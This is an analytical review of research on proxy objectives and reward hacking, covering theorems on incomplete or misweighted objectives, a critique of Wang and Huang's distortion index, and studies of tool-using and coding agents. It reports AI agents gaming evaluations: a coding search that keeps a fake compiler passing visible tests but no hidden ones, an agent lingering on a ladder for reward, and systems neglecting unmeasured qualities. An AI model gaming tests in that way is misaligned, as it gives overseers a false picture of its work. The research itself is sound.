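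Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Once we grant that losing a certain feature would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere, the conclusion follows from Theorem 1. But the assumption turns a condition about the geometry of sets into one people can judge without a utility scale. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers. If publishing papers of minimal significance would be worse than the status quo, however many the department published, then maximising the count must eventually do harm.

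All of these results concern the long run, and they don't establish how quickly a system reaches it. A system that stops early may stop while the principal is still gaining. If the support desk had stopped at (0, 0), optimising speed alone would have produced the best possible result.

### Naming everything that matters

The natural response to omission is to add the missing attributes to the score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if developers add all of them. In its framework, human value and the AI system's objective both rise with each of a finite list of attributes. The two can differ only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another, so the paper calls such an objective a tradeoff proxy.

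The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. A proxy is η-catastrophic if optimising it hard enough brings expected human value to η or below, whatever the optimisation method. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For any point on the frontier, the proof constructs an objective that rises with every attribute and peaks at that point.

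One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its developers trained it to optimise for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, and one point on the frontier of what the budget allows has the most meals and no customer satisfaction. A proxy can reward both attributes and still score highest at that point.

Suppose that neither quality in the support desk example can fall below −3. A 1% error in the proxy's weights then does as much harm as leaving thoroughness out altogether. The frontier is the straight line from (−3, 3) to (3, −3), and its worst points are the two ends, each worth −20.1. Suppose the proxy is 1.01s₁ + s₂, which includes both qualities but gives speed 1% more weight. On the frontier s₂ equals −s₁, so the proxy equals 0.01s₁ and is highest at (3, −3), the same point that optimising speed alone would select.

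The proxy −2exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) has a far larger error in its weights but the right shape. It counts speed double, yet optimising it leads to a speed of only 0.35, where utility is −2.12, close to the best value of −2. The reward for speed shrinks as speed grows, so at some point adding thoroughness raises the proxy more. A curved constraint can provide the same protection. If the recommender's proxy included all four attributes and gave one of them 1% too much weight, the total would fall short of 20 by less than 0.001. Misweighting is therefore a mild fault only where returns diminish, either in the score itself or in what the resources can produce. A checklist that adds points at a constant rate for each quality has no diminishing returns in its score to protect it.

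Cross and colleagues also ask when optimising a complete proxy can lead to the worst outcome of all. For some pair of human values and proxy, this is possible exactly when the feasible region contains a state for which no other feasible state is at least as good on every attribute and none is at least as bad on every attribute. A diamond-shaped region has such corners, but Cross and colleagues consider these regions "not terribly natural". The support desk has no such state, since (−3, −3) is at least as bad as every other state on both speed and thoroughness.

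This weakens the case for completeness but does not overturn it. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, optimising any incomplete proxy drives the omitted attributes to their minimum values. Optimising a complete proxy may lead to an equally bad state or a very good one, depending on the exchange rates it sets between attributes. Including every attribute in the objective guarantees that the system will optimise for all of them as it moves towards the frontier, but the developers still have to get the exchange rates roughly right.

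### Small errors in a complete score

Cross and colleagues study two other frameworks in which developers check the proxy's values for whole states of the world instead of its attributes. In the first, the world has finitely many states and the developers limit the share of states that the proxy values wrongly. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The proxy matches human values for three of them and gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

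In the second framework, states vary continuously and small disagreements don't count. The developers can make larger disagreements as rare as they like. A catastrophic proxy still exists, because adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its worst point creates one. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy isn't particularly natural. Their theorems prove that bad proxies can pass a test, but don't give the probability that training would produce one.

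A more natural error is to reward progress towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this error in a system with three states. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. At each step the system can stay or try to move. A move from the ordinary state to the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability ε. The stepping stone leads to the goal, and the goal leads back to the ordinary state.

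With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward in the ordinary state and at the goal, but gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because people like to see progress. Under the proxy, staying on the stepping stone then earns 5 per step, while moving on earns about 1.03. The system therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, which is the lowest possible average and worse than remaining in the ordinary state for ever.

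Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute the danger to two features of the environment: the system can't visit the rewarding states often, and it can linger in states that can lead to a later reward but give little now. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward model rewarded getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

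### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum precision for objectives that judge only outcomes. The baseline is the best that a system can achieve without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. A robot controlled by a random network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The paper compares this baseline with the result of a highly capable system pursuing an unrelated goal and rearranging the world to suit it. An outcome counts as a catastrophe if its value falls below a threshold set between these two levels.

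To keep expected performance above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true objective. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single acceptable outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system can bring about any particular outcome. The second factor arises because people settle the objective without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow, so the objective has to include many acceptable outcomes in case some are impossible.

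For an AI system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses, and the minimum is very sensitive to them. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for pursuing an unrelated goal (including the formula's small allowance for variation), and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, which fits in a 300-kilobyte file. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

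The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem about weak optimisation. The system maximises the proxy multiplied by a number λ, minus a penalty for departing from the harmless starting behaviour. The penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model close to its reference version. Provided the harmless policies are not all equally good in practice, some proxy and some value of λ leave people better off than at the start, however little information they can convey about what they want. But the theorem only proves that such a pair exists, so a developer who already has a reward model can't use it to work out how much optimisation is too much.

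## Does a finite evaluation make neglect inevitable in a trained AI system?

The theorems about incomplete objectives describe a system that optimises its proxy as far as it can. Wang and Huang's preprint of March 2026 argues that any training against a finite evaluation, if it works at all, will produce an AI system that puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation omits. It calls this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

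The preprint doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed or to have received a published reply. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of its predictions to future work, so for now the claim rests on the mathematics, which is short enough to check step by step.

### Four axioms and a mixed objective

The first axiom is that quality has several dimensions. There are N of them, and the principal gives dimension i a true weight of wᵢ. The second is that the evaluation is finite, in the sense that it returns K separate signals and K is smaller than N. The third is that training is effective, so the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation. The fourth is that the system has a limited effort budget. (A fifth axiom, about how qualities multiply when a system can use many tools, supports a separate result about growing neglect.)

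The axioms don't determine how a system divides its effort, so the model has to be more specific. The quality of each dimension depends only on the effort the system spends on it, with diminishing returns. The system then divides its budget as if it were maximising this mixture:

λ × score + (1 − λ) × true value

The score is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by its weight in the evaluation, rᵢ. The true value is the same sum with the true weights, wᵢ. Wang and Huang call λ, a number between 0 and 1, the alignment gap. At 0 the system acts entirely on what the principal values, and at 1 entirely on the score. Each dimension therefore has an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. For an omitted dimension, which the preprint calls "non-contractible", rᵢ is zero, so the effective weight is only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

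According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, accounts of this kind explain how qualities an evaluation omits can stay under-optimised without a malicious agent. The survey lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities separately from exploiting test cases or manipulating the software that runs them, and warns against combining these mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking.

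The training method enters the model only through the weights and λ, so Wang and Huang can claim that the result covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and its main alternatives. These include Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges answers against written principles, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Why the system moves effort away from omitted qualities

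According to Proposition 1(a), if λ is above zero, every omitted dimension gets less effort than it would in the best allocation of the same budget.

The proof starts from the best allocation, where a little more effort would add the same true value in every dimension. Otherwise, the principal would gain from moving effort between dimensions. Suppose the system then moves a little effort from an omitted dimension to a measured one. The score rises, but the true value hardly changes because the loss in one dimension roughly equals the gain in the other. The mixture of true value and score therefore rises, so the system makes the move.

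This shows that the system moves away from the best allocation, but it doesn't yet show that every omitted dimension loses effort. The model scales the true weights of all omitted dimensions by the same factor, 1 − λ, so the system has no reason to favour one over another. They therefore either all gain effort or all lose it.

Suppose the omitted dimensions all kept at least their best amounts of effort. Because the budget is fixed, some measured dimension would have no more than its best amount. Extra effort there would be worth at least as much to the principal as extra effort on the omitted dimensions, and it would also raise the score. The system would gain by moving effort there, so it could not have settled on this allocation.

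Given the model and a positive score weight for each measured dimension, the argument proves the weakest of the three claims about neglect, that omitted qualities get less effort than would be best. "Equilibrium" here means only that the system can't improve its own mixture by dividing its effort differently. The evaluator doesn't act in this part of the model, so the result doesn't rule out correcting the problem by changing the evaluation.

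### The distortion index

Wang and Huang also want to predict which qualities will suffer. Their distortion index divides a dimension's effective weight by its true weight:

Dᵢ = (λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ) / wᵢ

The index is 1 when the evaluation gives a dimension its true weight, and 1 − λ for every omitted dimension, however important.

To calculate it, an evaluator lists the quality dimensions and asks experts or users how much each matters. The evaluator then measures how strongly the reward model responds to each one. If the model's inner workings are available, the evaluator can use its gradient, which is the rate at which the reward changes with small changes in the input. Otherwise, the evaluator can alter one quality of an answer at a time and see how the reward changes. An employer can rarely examine a worker's incentives this precisely. The evaluator still needs a value for λ, though, which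 the gradient doesn't provide.

The preprint uses the same framework to explain sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and length gaming (padding answers) in language models. In its explanation, sycophancy arises when the reward gives too much weight to agreement, and length gaming when it gives too much weight to length. The omitted qualities suffer because agreement and length take up effort that could have gone to them.

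This works only if agreement and length have some positive value. If extra length is worth nothing, the index divides by zero. If flattery is harmful, with a true weight of −1 and a score weight of 3, then the index is −1 at λ = 0.5. Wang and Huang would read such a low value as severe under-investment in flattery, even though the system is being rewarded for it.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, has adopted the idea but calculates a different number. Its index for each quality is 1 minus that quality's coverage by a set of test probes, measured as a fraction of the best-covered quality's coverage. A quality that no probe tests gets an index of 1, which in the preprint means faithful weighting. The formula includes neither the true weights nor λ, so it shows which qualities the probes neglect but not how much effort a system will withdraw from them.

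### A case where the index misleads

In Corollary 1(b), Wang and Huang claim that a dimension with an index above 1 will get too much effort and one with an index below 1 too little. The following examples, which are not from the preprint, show that this rule is wrong.

In this example, three dimensions each have a true weight of 1. Spending e units of effort on a dimension produces a quality of 2√e, the budget is 3 units, and λ is 0.5. The best allocation is one unit each, for a total value of 6. The evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 5, and it omits the third. With this production function, the system allocates effort to each dimension in proportion to the square of its effective weight.

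| Dimension | Weight in the evaluation | Effective weight | Index | Best effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

The total value falls to 4.93, 18% below the best. As Proposition 1(a) predicts, the omitted dimension gets far too little effort. The first dimension also gets only about a third of the effort it should, even though the evaluation overweights it and its index is above 1. The second dimension is so heavily overweighted that it draws effort away from both others.

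The index above which a dimension gets too much effort depends on how scarce effort is. The budget multiplier, which is the gain from one more unit of budget, measures this scarcity. An extra unit adds 1 to the true value in the best allocation, and 1.87 to the system's own mixture in the system's allocation. A dimension gets too much effort only if its index exceeds the ratio of the second multiplier to the first, which is 1.87 here. The first dimension's index is 1.1, so it does not get too much effort.

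Let g′(e) be the extra quality from a little more effort. The system chooses effort so that (effective weight) × g′(e) equals its multiplier in every dimension. In the best allocation, (true weight) × g′(e) equals the other multiplier. Dividing the first equation by the second puts the ratio of the multipliers on one side. It shows that g′ is lower in the system's allocation, and effort therefore higher, exactly when the index exceeds that ratio.

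Changing the units exposes the same error. If the evaluator divides all the score weights by ten, the three indices become 0.56, 0.75 and 0.5. By Corollary 1(b), every dimension should then get too little effort, which is impossible when the system spends the whole budget. The actual efforts are 0.84, 1.50 and 0.67, and the index that separates too much effort from too little is 0.61. The total value is 5.91, only 1.5% below the best, so the neglect that is unavoidable under Proposition 1(a) can be very small.

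Corollary 1(a) uses the index to rank dimensions. The ranking is reliable when all the true weights are equal, because the best effort is then the same for every dimension and a higher index always means more effort. With unequal weights it can point to the wrong problem. Suppose dimension A has a true weight of 1 and the score omits it, B has a true weight of 2 and a score weight of 0.4, and C has a true weight of 1 and a score weight of 5. With λ still at 0.5 and a budget of 6, the results are:

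| Dimension | Index | Best effort | Actual effort | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 | 0.81 | 4.40 |
| C | 3.0 | 1 | 5.05 | none |

A has the lowest index, so someone following the ranking would add monitoring there first. But B loses more effort, and the principal's loss from it is over three times as large. In this example the ranking correctly shows which dimension loses the larger share of its best effort, though with other production functions the ranking can be wrong about even that.

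Wang and Huang extend the index to cases where the value of a quality changes as it improves. They replace the fixed weights with the rates of change at the system's final allocation, so the results hold only near that allocation. An evaluator also has to know the final allocation before calculating the index, even though the index is meant to predict it.

None of this affects Proposition 1(a), because its proof doesn't use the dividing line. The index can help find distorted weights, but it can't by itself show whether a measured quality will get too much or too little effort.

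### Assumptions behind the result

Besides the axioms, the proof depends on the more specific assumptions of the model, and these are easier to deny.

One assumption is separable production, which means that work on one quality does nothing for another. Wang and Huang also discuss cases where work on one quality does help another, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They say omitted qualities can then "free-ride" on the measured ones, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as some omitted quality is not perfectly correlated with any measured one.

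The ten-hour report gives a counterexample. When each hour spent on accuracy did as much for clarity as fifteen minutes of direct work, a small loss remained. Suppose instead that each hour of checking facts improves clarity as much as half an hour of direct work. The 10–0 split is then worth √10 + √5 ≈ 5.40, more than any other split (9–1, for example, is worth 5.35). The score still covers only accuracy, and the writer can still improve clarity on its own, so the two are imperfectly correlated. But a writer who thinks only of the score now produces the best possible report. In this example, the distortion disappears once the spillover reaches about 23 minutes per hour.

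Another assumption is that the system uses up a fixed budget while the measured qualities could still improve. The fourth axiom, that resources are finite, doesn't quite guarantee this. If each of the three dimensions reached its highest possible quality after one unit of effort, a budget of 3 would be enough for all of them. The system would gain nothing from further work on the measured dimensions, so it would put its remaining effort into the omitted one, because part of its objective follows true value. A programming model that easily passes every test in a set might be in this position, provided it gives some weight to more than the tests.

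An omitted quality can receive more effort if the total budget grows. In the three-dimension example, it gets 2.4% of the budget, so after a fifteenfold increase it would get slightly more effort than an equal split of the original budget would have given it.

The most demanding assumption is that, apart from the score, the system's objective weights every quality in exactly the right proportions. If the evaluation gave no weight to anything, the system would maximise (1 − λ) times the true value and arrive at the best allocation. So within this model, even the best evaluation can only leave the system's choices unchanged, and any evaluation with an omission makes them worse.

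Wang and Huang's model doesn't include any benefit from training on an evaluation. In real training, scores are one of the main ways developers teach an AI system what people value. Holmstrom and Milgrom's account does include a benefit, because a bonus leads to more work as well as causing harm. Since Wang and Huang's model leaves this out, developers can't use it to judge whether training on an incomplete evaluation is better or worse than not training on it.

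The model also doesn't account for a system that starts with bad habits. A language model learns from large amounts of text before developers apply a reward, and that text may make it too cautious or too formal, for example. Suppose the system's habits give the third dimension a weight of 8 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. That dimension then gets 1.83 units of effort, more than the best amount of 1, even though the evaluation omits it. Moving effort from that dimension to the measured qualities could be an improvement.

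### One number can cover every quality

The second axiom compares the number of signals with the number of dimensions. An evaluation with fewer signals than dimensions doesn't necessarily omit any of the dimensions, although Wang and Huang conclude that it must.

Suppose the client in the ten-hour example pays according to a single number, the true worth of the report, √a + √c. There is one signal and two dimensions, so the second axiom holds. But every change in accuracy or clarity changes the payment, and the writer earns most by splitting the hours evenly. In the model, the score weights equal the true weights, each index is 1 whatever λ is, and there is no distortion.

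Conversely, neglect is possible even when there are more signals than dimensions, a case Wang and Huang list as outside their framework. If a client set three separate tests of accuracy and none of clarity, the writer would still have reason to neglect clarity.

The number of quality dimensions, N, also depends partly on how an analyst divides up quality. Wang and Huang acknowledge this, and reply that their results don't depend on the exact value of N as long as it exceeds K. But an analyst can always raise N above K, for instance by splitting accuracy into accuracy about dates and accuracy about names. The same accuracy score responds to both, so the split creates no new omission.

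Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one reward model could score a piece of work as a whole. They answer that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however complex the reward model is. They cite the data processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. They argue that a single score must compress all the work's qualities into one number, so the system can optimise in only one direction and the evaluation leaves every other direction uncontrolled.

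The score does lose information. A report with 7.5 hours spent on accuracy and 2.5 on clarity is worth 4.32, and so is one with those hours swapped, so a client who sees only that number can't tell whether the report is muddled or inaccurate. This makes faults harder to diagnose and may slow a system's learning from its scores, but it doesn't give the writer a reason to neglect either quality. If the score and the true value rise fastest in the same direction, that is the right direction to optimise in. Small moves at right angles to it leave the true value almost unchanged, so there is little need to control them.

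The preprint's procedure supports this reading. It requires measuring how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, although a standard reward model gives only one number. That would make little sense if one number could cover only one dimension.

No actual reward model matches the true objective. Some qualities may make little or no difference to the reward, because the people who compared the answers didn't notice them or because the reward model never learned to recognise them. An evaluator can investigate whether this happens in a particular evaluation by changing one quality at a time, but can't settle it by counting scores. Proposition 1(a) applies where the evaluation omits a quality and production and effort fit the proposition's model.

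### Can any imperfect proxy be safe to optimise?

An earlier impossibility result, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), uses a stricter standard, under which improving a proxy must never reduce the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. They are unhackable, and so meet the standard, if no such pair exists.

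One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. For instance, cleaning the attic instead of the kitchen raises the proxy but leaves the true reward the same. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because a clean attic alone scores higher on the proxy than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. Roughly, omissions are safe here when the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that the proxy includes.

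Misweighting gives a similar pattern. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

None of the safe cases remain safe when the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else earns an average reward of 0.1 per day, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns zero. The first policy scores higher, even though it gives the owner 0.1 clean rooms a day instead of 1.

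Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Random policies allow small changes to these frequencies in every possible direction. Unless the two sums rise and fall together or one is constant, some small change will raise one and lower the other.

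Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes to those policies are still possible. But for any finite set of policies that aren't all equivalent, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't simply reproduce the true reward's ranking.

This theorem covers more than omission, since a slight error in the weight of one quality is enough to make a proxy hackable. But it proves less about what will happen than Wang and Huang's proposition, which describes the allocation a system ends up with. Hackability requires only that some possible change would raise the proxy score while lowering true performance, even if training is unlikely to produce that change. Skalse and colleagues note that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing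 reward ranks that outcome too low. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to the question of whether people end up worse off. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

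By this definition, whether an allocation counts as reward hacking depends on the starting point, as the client's gain or loss did in the ten-hour example. Hackability and Proposition 1(a) don't depend on the starting point.

### Rare situations in a large task

A third argument for inevitability concerns situations that an evaluation never samples. Nayebi's AAAI paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. In this model, people and AI systems exchange messages until their expectations about each of M objectives are close enough, with high enough probability. Each task has D possible states. The paper then derives lower bounds on the communication or sampling that any method of a given kind needs in the worst case.

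Suppose two agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ by an amount ν, in some cases they need a number of samples at least proportional to 1/ν before they can begin to exchange messages. When the difference concerns an extremely rare state, ν can be as small as e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states in the task. With only 20 states, 1/ν can therefore reach about 485 million. Nayebi concludes that with large tasks and finite samples "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because evaluations will systematically under-cover rare states with high losses.

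A gap in the cases tested differs from an omitted dimension. An evaluator might score thousands of medical answers for accuracy and clarity but never see a question about drug doses for premature babies. The evaluation still measures both qualities, and a wrong dose would lower the score if such a question came up.

The bound shows that, in cases constructed to be hard, agents need a great deal of sampling to agree reliably about rare states. It doesn't show that too few samples will lead to reward hacking, or that a system will behave badly in a state nobody checked. A model that has learned to give correct doses for adults and older children may handle premature babies correctly or fail dangerously, depending on how it generalises. Nayebi also accepts that alignment can be tractable when there are few objectives and the method exploits the structure of the task.

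The bound that depends on the number of objectives, M, is more relevant to omission. Even agents with unlimited computing power and perfect rationality must, in the worst case, exchange a number of bits proportional to at least M × N² × log(1/ε), where N is now the number of agents and ε is how far apart their expectations may remain. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum. For these ideal agents, Nayebi also gives a method in which communication grows no faster than the cube of M, if the other quantities stay fixed. Covering more of what people value therefore takes substantially more communication, but the amount becomes prohibitive for such agents only if the list of values is itself enormous.

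## Does neglect grow as AI systems gain tools and capability?

Proposition 1 describes a system with a fixed set of quality dimensions and a fixed evaluation. Many language models now use tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a program that runs code, and developers keep adding more. Wang and Huang argue that each added tool makes the problem of omission worse, because the number of things that can go wrong grows faster than the number developers can check. They conclude that "hacking severity increases structurally and without bound".

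### Why coverage falls as developers add tools

Suppose an assistant has a calendar and an email program. It can use each of them well or badly, which gives two quality dimensions. It can also combine them badly, for example by sending an invitation before checking whether the time is free, which gives a third. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom generalises this. With T tools, the number of quality dimensions is at least

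T + α × T(T − 1)/2

Here T(T − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of tools, and α is the fraction of those pairs that interact, which the axiom assumes is above zero. Wang and Huang compare this to an old observation that the number of communication channels between the parts of a program grows with the square of the number of parts.

Proposition 2 adds an evaluation budget, C. If evaluating each dimension uses at least c of that budget, the evaluation can cover at most C/c dimensions. The number of dimensions grows with T², so if the budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero as the number of tools, T, rises.

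Wang and Huang expect that neglect will normally grow as AI systems gain tools. Connecting a new tool takes about the same work however many tools the system already has, but the hundredth tool adds up to 99 new interactions to check. To cover them all, evaluation effort would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, and they say nobody has observed such growth in any deployed system.

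For an illustration, suppose that one pair in ten interacts and developers can evaluate two dimensions per tool.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Dimensions the budget covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 20 | complete |
| 50 | 172.5 | 100 | 58% |
| 100 | 595 | 200 | 34% |
| 500 | 12,975 | 1,000 | 8% |

The proposition concerns very large numbers of tools, and the point at which coverage starts to fall depends on α and the budget. If only one pair in a hundred interacted, coverage would still be complete at 100 tools.

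### From falling coverage to greater harm

The fall in coverage follows arithmetically from the axiom and the budget condition. But Proposition 2 also includes the claim that, with enough tools, a system's distortion will exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. The proof of this claim relies on "the monotonicity of distortion" in the share of omitted dimensions, which is attributed to Proposition 1. Proposition 1 doesn't establish this relation, because it only compares a system's allocation with the best one under a single evaluation and doesn't compare evaluations with different coverage.

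A counterexample, not from the preprint, shows that the relation can fail. It uses the earlier example of three equally important dimensions, with square-root returns, a budget of 3 and λ = 0.5, where the best allocation is worth 6. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with a weight of 1, the system's allocation is worth 5.66. If the evaluation then adds the second dimension with a weight of 5, coverage doubles from one third to two thirds, but the value falls to 4.87 because the overweighted dimension draws effort away from both of the others.

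The claim fails even if the evaluation's weights are accurate. Suppose every dimension in the 500-tool illustration matters equally and the evaluation gives the true weight to each dimension it covers. With the same square-root returns, the system loses the following share of the best attainable value.

| Tools | Coverage | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | complete | 0% | 0% |
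| 50 | 58% | 4.6% | 19% |
| 100 | 34% | 5.7% | 31% |
| 500 | 8% | 2.9% | 42% |

When λ is 0.5, the percentage loss peaks at a coverage of one third and then shrinks as coverage falls further. Each evaluated dimension gets four times as much effort as an omitted one, but at 500 tools there are too few of them to take much from the rest. Each omitted dimension gets 81% of its optimal effort, compared with 50% at 100 tools. The absolute loss keeps growing because the best attainable value grows with the number of dimensions, but it levels off. When λ is 0.9, the percentage loss rises until about 420 tools. So whether falling coverage does more harm depends largely on how closely the system follows the score, which the axioms don't specify.

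Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important, and many interactions may matter very little. If each interaction in the 500-tool case mattered 1% as much as the proper use of a single tool, an evaluation that covered every tool and 500 of the interactions would cover 81% of the total weight, but still only 8% of the dimensions. A system with 500 tools may also need only four for a given task, which leaves at most six pairs that could interact.

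End-to-end tests weaken the cost argument too. If a test checks whether everyone received an invitation for a time when they were free, its score depends on how well the assistant used the calendar, used the email program and combined the two. Developers don't have to pay for three separate evaluations, because one score can depend on many qualities, as it did when the client paid for the true worth of the report. But such a test misses faults that don't affect the outcome it checks, such as the assistant reading private messages to find an address.

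### Do more tools make unevaluated work worse?

Wang and Huang derive a testable prediction that giving the same base model more tools should make it do worse on the dimensions nobody evaluates. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

Several studies vary the number of tools but measure only the quality that the benchmark scores. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in scenarios with seven. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models called functions less accurately when they were given more tools. *TimeART* (2026) held the task fixed, with models answering questions about data recorded over time, and raised the number of tools from 5 to 21. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.3% for a model without special training but rose from 48.5% to 57.1% for a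 model trained to use the tools.

Adding tools can lower quality for reasons unrelated to omission, because their descriptions take up space in the model's input and choosing between them becomes harder. To support the prediction that neglect grows, an experiment would have to show that unevaluated qualities suffer more than evaluated ones.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) came closest to such an experiment in *From Proof to Program*. They gave seven models 1,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with and without a tool for running Python code. They chose problems for which code is useful but can't replace reasoning, and judged the reasoning separately from the final answer.

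With the tool, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the reasoning got somewhat worse. In correct solutions, models left out 48.8% of the reference solution's steps, up from 46.2% without the tool. An AI judge comparing the two versions of each model preferred the reasoning without the tool 52.4% of the time on average. A typical fault was to check many cases by computer and treat the pattern as a proof. The gap in reasoning tended to widen as models called the tool more often.

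This resembles neglect of an omitted quality, since a benchmark that marks only final answers would have shown an improvement. But the effect was small, and the judge preferred the tool-assisted reasoning for two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The gap may have widened because harder problems lead to both more tool calls and weaker reasoning. The experiment compared one tool with none, so it can't show what happens as interactions between tools increase. It also doesn't establish whether the models' training had rewarded good reasoning.

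*ReVision* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared one model with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. The overall score measured accuracy, yet it hid these losses because gains on other questions outweighed them.

### Programs whose parts don't work together

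Interactions between a program's features raise the same difficulty as interactions between tools. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates.

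Every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. On one database task, a program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had built each type of query separately, so queries that combined them failed.

The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The number of visible tests hardly changed, from an average of 53 for 5,100 lines of code in the smallest tasks to 54 for 45,600 lines in the largest. This fits the idea that neglect grows when evaluation doesn't grow with the task, but large programs are also harder to write, and an agent that fails a hidden test may be unable to do the work.

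Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but had lacked an incentive to. On several other tasks the gap barely moved. On a C compiler it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands, so better test coverage could widen the gap when an agent lacked the ability to do the work.

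More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results either. In one run, the search process found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, then discarded it for a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare, but failures to make features work together or to handle unusual cases accounted for much more of the gap, so this study is more relevant to omission than most research on reward hacking is.

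### Does greater capability make neglect worse?

Pan and colleagues studied this question systematically in 2022, before language-model agents were common. In their simulations, they varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where larger networks reduced the true reward, it dropped suddenly at a certain size. When cars had to merge onto a motorway, for example, small networks let them in, while larger ones held them on the slip road. This raised the proxy, average speed, but lengthened the average journey.

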